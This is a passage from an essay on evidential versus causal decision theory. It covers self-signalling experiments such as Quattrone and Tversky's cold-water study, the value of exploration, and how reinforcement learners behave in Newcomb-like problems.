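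*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) questions whether the gambler is a good model for a computer program. A gambler may not know why he wants to play M1, but a program's interface fixes what can influence its output. A learning program with access to the program that makes the choices can therefore probably observe their causes. This objection is convincing when software examines its own proposed acts, but less so when the proposal comes from a person.

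Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of that kind in their 2026 paper, in which a system decides whether to restock a shop. Influences that the system can't observe affect both the manager's orders and the shop's results. The system does best by finding out what the manager is about to order and doing the opposite, which succeeds 90% of the time, while following the manager succeeds 10% of the time. A fully automatic system that never asked the manager would lose this information, however well it tracked the stock. Because asking takes up the manager's time, they also study how a system should choose when to ask if it can ask only a limited number of times.

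## The cold-water experiment: choosing an act for what it shows about oneself

The gambler could learn from his first impulse because he felt it before thinking about what it would show. In the early 1980s, two psychologists gave students a chance to act in a way that would suggest their hearts were healthy, and most of the students did so.

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that indicate good outcomes without causing them. Their 38 undergraduate subjects thought they were helping with research on athletics, according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023). *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes the procedure. Each student first held an arm in cold water until the pain was too much. The researchers then told the students that some people are born with a heart condition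 that shortens their lives, and that exercise affects these people's tolerance of cold differently than other people's. They also showed charts of how long people with each type of heart live. One group heard that a good heart makes people tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and the other heard the opposite. Everyone then spent a minute on an exercise bike and put an arm back in the water.

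Most students' times changed in the direction they had heard was healthy. Numbness or tiredness can't explain this, because either would have pushed both groups' times the same way. Showing off can't explain it either, since one group had to give up sooner to look healthy.

When the researchers asked, most students denied having tried to change their times. *Quattrone and Tversky's Experiment on Self-Deception* (Exploring Your Mind, 2020), a popular account, reports that 29 of the 38 denied it and that 60% of them believed their hearts were healthy. The few who admitted trying had less faith in the diagnosis, according to a Stanford University News Service (1993) report from a colloquium on self-deception. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe them as pessimistic about their hearts.

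Some students may only have wanted to look healthy to the researchers, or to give them the result they seemed to expect. The deniers' confidence counts a little against this, because someone performing for others has no reason to feel reassured. But the 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how many students would have felt confident anyway.

### A vote as a sign of other votes

The companion study asked 315 undergraduates whether they would vote in an imaginary election. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, an anonymous set of student notes, describes the setup. The two parties have 4 million supporters each, and there are 4 million independents. Some students read that the independents would decide the result, because both parties' supporters would turn out at the same rate. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party with the higher turnout would win.

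One more vote has the same effect on the count in both stories. But in the second, a supporter who votes can take her own vote as a sign that people like her are voting too, and that her party will win. More students said they would vote after reading the second story.

People may not do in a real election what they say they would do on a questionnaire, an objection raised on Wikisum. According to Wikisum, students who read the second story were also more likely to think that their own vote would influence other supporters. That belief gives them a causal reason to vote, though probably a mistaken one, so their answers may not show that they would vote for the sake of a sign. The cold-water study is better evidence that people act for the sake of a sign, because it is harder to believe that holding an arm in cold water can change the heart one was born with.

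### Outcome and self-image

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec built a model of this behaviour in the 1990s, which they called self-signalling. They assume that a person has some trait that matters to her, that she can't discover by introspection, and that her acts may reveal. Let θ be a possible value of the trait and θ₀ its actual value. The total value of an act x is

V(x, θ₀) = u(x, θ₀) + λ Σ_θ v(θ) × c(θ | x)

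The first term, u(x, θ₀), is how much she likes or dislikes the outcome itself. In the cold-water case, θ₀ is her sensitivity to cold, and the first term is the discomfort of staying in the water for x seconds. In the second term, v(θ) is how pleased or upset she would be to discover that the trait has the value θ, and c(θ | x) is her credence in θ after seeing herself do x. λ is the weight she gives to what her act reveals about the trait. If λ is zero, only the discomfort determines when she takes her arm out.

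The formula doesn't specify what she will conclude from her act, and Bodner and Prelec consider two rules for this. Under the face-value rule, she assumes that she chose x only for its outcome, so she gives credence only to values of θ for which u(x, θ) is at least as high as u(y, θ) for every alternative y. If she stays in the water for longer, she infers that the cold bothers her less. Under the other rule, which discounts for the motive, she knows that she also cares about the sign, so she gives credence only to values of θ for which V(x, θ) is at least as high as V(y, θ) for every y. Someone very sensitive to cold might also have stayed in for the sake of the news, so a long time in the water is weaker evidence that the cold doesn't bother her much.

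Mijović-Prelec and Prelec explain why people who discount signs may still bother with them. A student who has made no progress on her dissertation for years tells her friends that she will finish it on schedule. She may not believe a word of it, but she keeps saying it because, if she said that she wouldn't finish, she would believe that completely.

### How wanting a sign can spoil it

The truth about themselves mattered to the students and the model's agents only because it could make them feel better or worse. Choosing an act because it would be a good sign can leave someone much worse off if they have another use for the truth.

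Suppose that what the students heard about hearts is true, and that a woman takes the test to help her decide whether to see a doctor. Her credence that she has a bad heart is 0.4. Seeing the doctor leads to treatment, and the outcomes have the same values as in the blood-test story. If she is healthy, the outcome is worth 100 untreated and 80 treated. If she is ill, it is worth 0 untreated and 70 treated. When people hold on only as long as comes naturally, 90% of those with good hearts and 10% of those with bad hearts last longer after exercise than before. The table shows 1,000 people like her.

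| | Good heart | Bad heart | Share with a bad heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts longer | 540 | 40 | 7% |
| Doesn't last longer | 60 | 360 | 86% |

Without the test, she should see the doctor, which is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76. If she takes the test naturally, she will see the doctor only if she doesn't last longer. That is worth

(540 × 100 + 40 × 0 + 60 × 80 + 360 × 70) / 1,000 = 84

so the value of information is 8.

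Now suppose that she is determined to last longer, and that anyone who tries hard enough can. If all 1,000 people tried hard enough, all of them would last longer, and 400 would still have bad hearts. Her credence that she has a bad heart should therefore stay at 0.4. If she discounts her result, she sees the doctor and can expect 76, as if she had never taken the test. If she takes her result at face value, her credence in a bad heart falls to 0.07 and she stays at home, believing that this is worth 93. It is worth only 60, so she would have done better not to take the test.

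The correlation in the table comes from people whose hearts helped determine when they stopped. When she decides to hold on regardless of her heart's condition, her heart no longer affects when she stops. In the notation of the casino example, her credence in a good heart is 0.93 given that she lasts longer, but only 0.6 given do(she lasts longer).

Straining might not destroy all the evidence. Perhaps everyone with a good heart can last longer by trying, but only half of those with bad hearts can. Then 800 out of 1,000 people would succeed, 200 of them with bad hearts, and success would lower her credence that her heart is bad from 0.4 to 0.25. But with these payoffs she should see the doctor whenever that credence is above about 0.22. She would go whether she succeeded or failed, so the value of information would still be zero.

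If she understands all this beforehand, EDT and CDT both advise her to take the test naturally. The difficulty comes when her arm hurts and she wants to take it out. If she knows that she has reached her natural limit, she already has the bad news, and the tickle defence applies. But she may not be able to tell pain she can't bear from pain she would rather not bear, and then a few more seconds may still look like good news to an evidentialist. The easiest remedy is for the doctor to explain what the result means only after the test.

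### Later experiments

No exact replication of the cold-water experiment is well known. Later studies have mostly looked for the same kind of behaviour using other tasks.

*The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* (2026) reports that when people got uncertain feedback on their own performance, their skin responses and behaviour showed some of the features of lying. The paper speculates that they may have deceived themselves before deceiving anyone else, or that they may have been telling a partial lie. *Causality and Self-Signaling in Economic Games* (2020) proposes that players value some of the signals they get from their own choices, which could explain play that otherwise looks irrational.

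Chance and colleagues (2015) ran a more direct test with people who had cheated. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, they gave people four tests of general knowledge, and gave some of them an answer key for the first. Before each later test, everyone predicted their own score. A score obtained with the key is weak evidence of what someone knows, so a person who properly allows for the key's help should not expect to repeat it. The researchers expected the cheats to predict too high at first and to lower their predictions gradually as they took tests without the answers, which is the "slow decay" of the title. *Binding lies* (Merzel and colleagues, 2015) discusses a similar experiment in which people overestimated their future scores even though they earned more for accurate predictions.

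Merzel and colleagues suggest that these people may have been trying to look honest to others. Someone who has just reported a brilliant score reveals that she cheated if she then predicts a poor one. This is a serious rival explanation, because she might accept a slightly smaller payment to avoid looking like a cheat.

Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, examined when people can treat an act they control as something they only observe. In four experiments, people were asked to track dots as fast as they could, after hearing that speed was a sign of either high or low intelligence. They adjusted their speed in the flattering direction when the feedback was vague, but not when it gave precise figures. This fits the cold-water study, since nobody can say exactly when pain becomes unbearable.

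Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested self-deception in a task where it cost money. They showed 85 students 100 Korean characters, which none of them could read, and asked whether each looked more male or more female. The right answer was whatever most people in an earlier group had said. The students then classified the same characters again in a new order, but this time they had to guess the sex of each one before seeing it. Every correct guess or classification earned 2 cents. The three best students also earned a $40 bonus, based on classifications in one group and on guesses in the other.

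A student who has guessed "male" and then sees a female-looking character can admit the mistake or decide that the character looks male. Deciding this can't make the guess right, and the student probably loses the 2 cents for classification. The table shows how often students reversed their original classification.

| Bonus for | Reversed to match the guess | Reversed to contradict the guess | Difference |
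|---|---|---|---|
| Classifications | 18.3% | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Guesses | 23.4% | 8.6% | 14.8 points |

If the students had just been inconsistent, the two kinds of reversal would have been about equally common. A liking for consistency could explain part of the difference, but it less easily explains why the difference more than doubled when the bonus was for guesses. But that bonus may have made students pay more attention to their guesses, which might have given the guesses more influence even without any wish for good news.

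The same task shows when someone who discounts completely will still deceive herself. Let a be the value of a correct guess and r the value of a correct classification. Suppose she has guessed "male", and deep down she is sure that the character is female. If she always confirms her guesses, saying "male" tells her nothing and leaves her credence that it is male at 0.5. Saying "female" would lower it to 0. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec calculate that she will say "male" if λ is above 2r/a. Their calculation omits that saying "female" would also make her certain of having classified the character correctly. Including this raises the threshold to 2r/(a − r), and she will deceive herself only if a correct guess is worth more to her than a correct classification.

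### What the deniers believed

Quattrone and Tversky thought many of the deniers believed that they had not tried to change their times and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. In *Real Self-Deception*, Mele (1998) replies that the second belief explains nothing. To shift their times, the students needed to want a healthy heart and to believe that a shift would be evidence of one. The same wish could then have led them to believe, falsely, that they weren't trying. Most people think they have no control over their pain threshold, which would have made this easier to believe.

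Mijović-Prelec and Prelec answer that whatever shifted the students' times must have registered both the natural time and the altered one, so it had to manufacture evidence as well as misread it. That seems right, but people can adjust to something without having a belief about it, as they do when keeping their balance, so Mele's simpler account is still tenable. On either account, most of the students failed to discount their results, and Tversky told the colloquium that this denial was essential to concluding that they were healthier.

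### Preferring not to know

The self-signalling formula does not by itself imply that someone who cares about her self-image will avoid tests. If the woman takes the cold-water test naturally, she can't expect good or bad news on balance, just as with the blood test. The second term of the formula is linear in her credences, so the relief and distress she can expect cancel out.

She has a reason to avoid the test only if bad news would hurt more than good news would help. Suppose she has peace of mind, worth 20 points to her, as long as her credence in a bad heart is below 0.5. The test then has a 42% chance of raising that credence to 0.86, in which case she would lose the 20 points. Her expected loss is 8.4 points, slightly more than the 8 she gains from choosing better, so she should decline the test. This is consistent with Good's theorem because what she learns would change a payoff,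 just as the summary spoiled the crime novel. CDT also recommends declining, since the test would cause the distress.

### Whether it is rational

Relief can also be a causal reason for seeking good signs. A student who holds on because feeling healthy is pleasant is acting to cause that feeling, even though holding on doesn't change her heart. Holding on added only a few seconds of discomfort, and taking an arm out early added none. A student who wanted relief might also take a pill that made her feel sure of her health, which EDT does not recommend. So the experiment doesn't show that the students reasoned as evidentialists.

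The experiment gives evidential decision theory (EDT) little support, even if the subjects who denied shifting their times did act to get good news about themselves. EDT uses an agent's credences given all her evidence, and the deniers' evidence included their motive to shift their times. If they ignored this motive, they were mistaken about how much their times proved. An evidentialist who took it into account might have found that holding on gave her almost no evidence about herself.

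The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who organised the Stanford colloquium, defended the students. He thinks that providing evidence today of one's salvation is a form of rationality in its own right, alongside planning for future benefits. His example is the Calvinists, who believed that God had chosen the saved before they were born, and who did good works as a sign of having been chosen. Quattrone and Tversky argued in 1985 that a Calvinist may have a stronger motive to behave well than a Catholic, because one sin is enough to show that he is not among the chosen. As with the dissertation, the bad sign may be convincing even if the good one is not. Many people act this way, but that doesn't settle whether it is rational. A causalist will say that the wish for a good sign explains why Calvinists might do good works, but no more justifies them than the million dollars justifies taking one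 box.

*A Response to Prelec* discusses the Calvinist's single sin together with a former smoker who is considering one cigarette. God's choice is already made, though hidden from the Calvinist, but whether the former smoker will smoke next week is not yet settled. If smoking one cigarette would convince her that she can't quit, and she would then stop trying, that is an effect of smoking it, and CDT gives her a reason to refuse.

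## Repeated choice: trying an action to learn how it pays

Many choices recur, and what someone learns from acting today can improve her later choices. She may therefore have good reason to try an option that looks worse. People who study learning call this exploration.

Suppose a woman sells fruit at a market with two days left to run. Her usual pitch earns $60 a day. She has never used the pitch by the gate, and thinks it equally likely to earn $100 a day or nothing. For a single day the gate is worth $50, so she would stay where she is. Over two days the values are

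stay: $60 + $60 = $120

try the gate, then choose: 0.5 × ($100 + $100) + 0.5 × ($0 + $60) = $130

Trying the gate costs her an expected $10 on the first day. But half the time she learns that it is the better pitch and earns an extra $40 on the second day, so the value of information is $20.

If her usual pitch earned $L, trying the gate would cost L − 50 dollars on the first day and add an expected 0.5 × (100 − L) dollars on the second. The cost and the gain are equal when L is about 66.67, so she should accept a first-day loss of up to about $16.67. With ten days left, she could use what she learned on nine of them, so she should accept a first-day loss of up to about $41. On the last day, she should not accept any loss for the sake of learning.

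In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) give a general formula in which the value of an act is its expected immediate payoff plus the value of choosing well next time with updated credences, discounted for the delay. Good's theorem implies that the information is worth at least zero, but the fruit seller still has to compare its value with its cost.

She pays that price only because she has to work at the gate to learn about it. In *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024) point out that research on such problems has tied learning about an option to taking it since the 1950s, although investors, for example, can evaluate projects they have no money in. If the fruit seller could send her brother to watch the gate while she worked at her usual pitch, she could expect $60 + $80 = $140.

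These sums depend heavily on the credences she starts with. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, simulated a choice between two options where, in some worlds, the option that usually paid better occasionally lost 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds had this danger, a learning program that started with the right credence had a catastrophe rate of 4%, while one that started with a credence of only 1% had a rate of 65%. A third program, which guarded against the worst case instead of assigning the danger a probability, also had a rate of 4%. But when most worlds were safe, it typically fell about 40 points short of the best possible result, compared with 0.4 for an ordinary program with the right credence.

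### When trying something is bad news about it

EDT and CDT agree about the fruit seller as long as her choice is no evidence about the gate. Now suppose that the gate earns nothing if a rival has booked the stall next to it, and that the rival, who is good at guessing when she will move, has already decided whether to book. Her credence that the gate is good is 0.4 on the supposition that she tries it and 0.55 on the supposition that she doesn't. (If she thinks there is a one in three chance that she will try it, this fits her overall credence of 0.5.) Then

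V(try) = 0.4 × $200 + 0.6 × $60 = $116, and V(stay) = $120

while CDT still compares $130 with $120. The evidentialist stays at her usual pitch and the causalist tries the gate.

Here only the first choice is evidence. In a longer plan, later choices may be evidence too, and an evidentialist has to decide whether to count them before she reaches them. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, find two natural ways to extend EDT to a series of acts and observations, but only one way to extend CDT. All of them use sophisticated choice, and all calculate the value of an act by taking each thing the agent might observe next, adding its payoff to the value of what follows, and weighting the total by her credence that she will observe it. They differ in where that credence comes from:

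- Action-based EDT uses her credence given what has happened so far and the act she is about to perform.
- Policy-based EDT uses her credence given all that and everything her policy would have her do afterwards.
- CDT uses her credence given what has happened so far, on the assumption that something outside her imposes the next act.

CDT has no separate policy-based form. It treats an act as imposed from outside, and an imposed act is no evidence about hidden facts, so imposing her later acts as well adds no information about what she will observe next.

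### The kitten and the doctor

One example involves a parasite that makes people ill and attracts them to cats. A man thinks there is a 50% chance that he has it. If he sees a doctor, who will cure him if necessary, he loses 4 points in total. If he has the parasite and doesn't see the doctor, he loses 10. He is certain to meet a kitten if he is healthy, but has only a 20% chance of meeting it if he is infected. Petting it is worth 1 point. Infected people who meet the kitten pet it 80% of the time, and healthy people 20%.

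An evidentialist who meets the kitten won't pet it, because petting it would be a bad sign. His credence that he has the parasite is then only 1/21. Under action-based EDT, staying away is worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −4.3

where 0.4 is the chance that he meets no kitten, which would prove that he is infected. He therefore sees the doctor. A causalist would pet the kitten, but she values staying away at −4.4 and sees the doctor too.

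Under policy-based EDT, he already counts it as good news that he wouldn't pet a kitten if he met one. Everitt and colleagues calculate that not seeing the doctor is then worth −3.5, so he doesn't go. Whether he sees the doctor now depends on evidence from a choice about petting that he may never face.

This figure arises because, in the model, a man who meets no kitten still makes a second choice between "yes" and "no". The choice has no effect, and he is equally likely to choose either. His policy prescribes "no", so the calculation excludes the half of these cases in which he chooses "yes", and he is infected in all of them. Without this idle choice, staying away would be worth −5.1 and both forms of EDT would recommend the doctor.

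We can restore the disagreement by treating the policy as a trait. Suppose 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people are disposed to pet any kitten they meet. If he supposes that he lacks this disposition, his credence that he is infected is 0.2, and staying away is worth −2.

Whether he should rely on that depends on why he wouldn't pet the kitten. If kittens have never appealed to him, he has real evidence that he is healthy, and a causalist in his position should use it too. But if he would leave the kitten alone only because petting it would be bad news, he has learned almost nothing about his health, because an infected man who reasoned the same way would also leave it alone. The woman who was determined to keep her arm in the cold water likewise learned almost nothing about her health.

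Action-based EDT has its own awkward result. He has a 50% chance of losing 10 points and knows that he won't pet the kitten, so by his present credence, staying away from the doctor is worth −5. Action-based EDT values it at −4.3 because it already includes the reassurance he will get from leaving the kitten alone. If the doctor charged 4.5 points, he would therefore stay away, even though going is better by his present credence.

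Action-based and policy-based EDT also assign different values to the plan of looking into Newcomb's opaque box and then taking only that box, whatever it contains. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the plan is worth $500,000 under action-based EDT and $990,000 under policy-based EDT. But neither recommends looking, because both, unlike Meacham's theory, let the agent abandon the plan after seeing the contents.

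So far the agents have started with all the credences they need. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) remarks that decision theorists seem to have no formal account of how to assign the conditional probabilities that problems like Newcomb's require. A record of past acts and results would give an evidentialist some basis for these probabilities, but it may not be enough for a causalist. Everitt and colleagues show that two models can agree on how often each result follows each act but differ on what was already settled, in which case CDT can give different advice.

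### A learner in Newcomb's problem

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that start with no theory of this kind. These agents are programs that estimate each act's payoff from experience, usually choose the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes try the others. The payoff depends on the act and on the agent's policy, meaning the probability with which it chooses each act. The environment may respond to that policy but can't predict an individual random choice.

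In one version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 points or nothing, and the transparent box holds 5. The chance that the opaque box holds the 10 points equals the learner's chance of taking only that box.

| Chance of taking one box | Average when it takes one | Average when it takes both | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

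The best policy is to always take one box. But under every policy, the learner earns 5 points more on average when it takes both. It learns this and takes both boxes more often, so the opaque box is full less often and the average payoff of each choice falls. It ends up earning 5 points a round instead of the 10 it would earn by always taking one box.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy settles down, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act the learner still chooses is one of the best available given the policy. The result assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate if its policy settles down, and that it increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate. Several standard learning methods meet these conditions if they keep trying every act and if small changes in policy make only small changes in payoffs.

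A learner that stops exploring can settle on more policies than one that keeps exploring. The acts it still chooses must earn equal rewards, but it may be wrong about acts it has given up. If it started by always taking one box and never tried taking both, it would keep earning 10 points a round. Exploring would harm it even though the result would be accurate. A learner that almost always takes one box does earn about 15 points when it occasionally takes both, but it would wrongly expect to keep earning 15 if it took both every time.

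A ratifiable policy may still be poor. Bell and colleagues describe a game in which two players get 2 points each if both choose A, 1 point each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. The opponent draws its choices from the learner's policy. If the learner almost always chooses B, so does the opponent, and an occasional A earns almost nothing on average. The learner can therefore settle on B, although always choosing A would earn twice as much.

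### Learners that never settle

At least one ratifiable policy always exists if payoffs change smoothly with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach one. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, Death knows how likely the learner is to go to each city, and goes to each with the same probability as the learner does. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. But one common kind of learner nearly always picks whichever act currently looks best, so it can never adopt that policy. If it mostly goes to Damascus, it learns that Aleppo is safer and switches, after which Damascus is safer.

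Another kind of learner chooses more evenly when its estimates are close, and gradually becomes more decisive. Bell and colleagues tested it in a version of the problem where going to Aleppo is worth 5 points even if Death is there. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and in simulations the learner reliably found this policy as long as it became decisive slowly enough.

This gradual approach doesn't always work. Bell and colleagues describe a problem with three acts, which they call the Repellor Problem, where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each act equally often. A learner whose policy is close to this one tends to move away from it, and they prove that under certain conditions the learner's policy almost surely never settles.

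They suspect that the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the learner. A learner that mostly plays rock finds that paper scores best, then scissors, then rock again. They have no proof that this must continue, but in their simulations learners of both kinds kept moving between the three. The learner would do best by always playing rock, which would draw every game and average 0. The even mixture, which is ratifiable, averages −3.

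### What a random trial leaves out

To learn which choice earns more in the repeated Newcomb game, an experimenter might toss a coin each round to decide what to take. She would find that taking one box earns 5 points on average and taking both earns 10. Those figures are correct for someone who tosses a coin. But someone who always takes one box earns 10, and someone who always takes both earns 5, so the trial ranks the choices in the wrong order for anyone who will make the same choice every round.

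Bell and colleagues give a more realistic example with self-driving cars. Suppose a car decides at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. The trial may well favour careful driving, because the car has fewer accidents and loses only a little time. But if a manufacturer then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, people will learn that these cars give way and will start cutting in front of them. Journeys will take longer than the trial suggested, and some of the safety benefit will disappear.

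The casino inspectors could have corrected their trial by asking each gambler which machine he had been about to play. Recording what the car was about to do wouldn't help, because the other drivers respond to what they expect it to do.

A better trial would compare whole policies. The manufacturer could make its cars drive carefully in one city and aggressively in another, long enough for local drivers to expect it. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier research generally found that learners who assign values to policies settle on the one with the highest average payoff among those they consider, as EDT would recommend. But such trials are slow, and an aggressive policy might injure people before anyone learned much from it.

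A causalist can accept the results of these trials when she is choosing a policy that others will respond to. The manufacturer's choice affects what drivers expect next month, which is an ordinary effect of the policy.

Some programs compare policies without any trials. In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque one holds $10 or nothing. If the predictor's accuracy is r, always taking only the opaque box earns an average of 10r dollars, and always taking both earns 11 − 10r. Their program takes only the opaque box when r is above 0.55. The program is given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment tests how it plans and does not show that a learner could discover the same policy.

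### Mistakes that no trial corrects

The fruit seller could calculate the value of trying the gate because she knew the gate might be good, but someone who is certain of a falsehood sees no value in testing it. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe whose members perform a ritual before dawn every day because they believe the sun wouldn't rise otherwise. The sun rises each morning as they expect, so they never have reason to change their minds. Skipping the ritual once would show them they were wrong, but they believe it would bring only disaster.

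Someone who is certain of a false belief discovers the mistake only if the act that seems best happens to test that belief. In another of their examples, a colonial governor is sure that a bounty on dead cobras will reduce the number of cobras. He offers it without expecting to learn anything, but local people start breeding cobras for the money, some escape, and he finds out that he was wrong.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a stranger mistake. A program chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill by searching for proofs about what each choice would bring. In logic, "if the program takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true whenever the program doesn't take the $10. With enough time to search, the program can prove both this statement and "if it takes the $5, it gets $5", so it takes the $5. Because it never takes the $10, it gets no feedback that would correct the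 error.

More trials don't always help either. Halpern and colleagues consider an agent with two acts, left and right, who is sure that one succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact both succeed 50% of the time. If she keeps choosing right, she becomes convinced from its results that left is the better act. She switches to left, finds it does no better, and eventually switches back. She will keep switching forever, much like the learner facing Death, although nobody is predicting her choices. The model treats every act as imposed from outside, so her choices themselves are not evidence about the hidden facts.

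Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent who suspects that she has overlooked something but can't say what. She assigns some probability to each act surprising her, and a value to being surprised. This gives her a reason to explore even when all the possibilities she can name count against it. But the reason is weak if her familiar options have good results. A tribe that has seen the sun rise every day, for example, would have to value a surprise very highly to skip the ritual.
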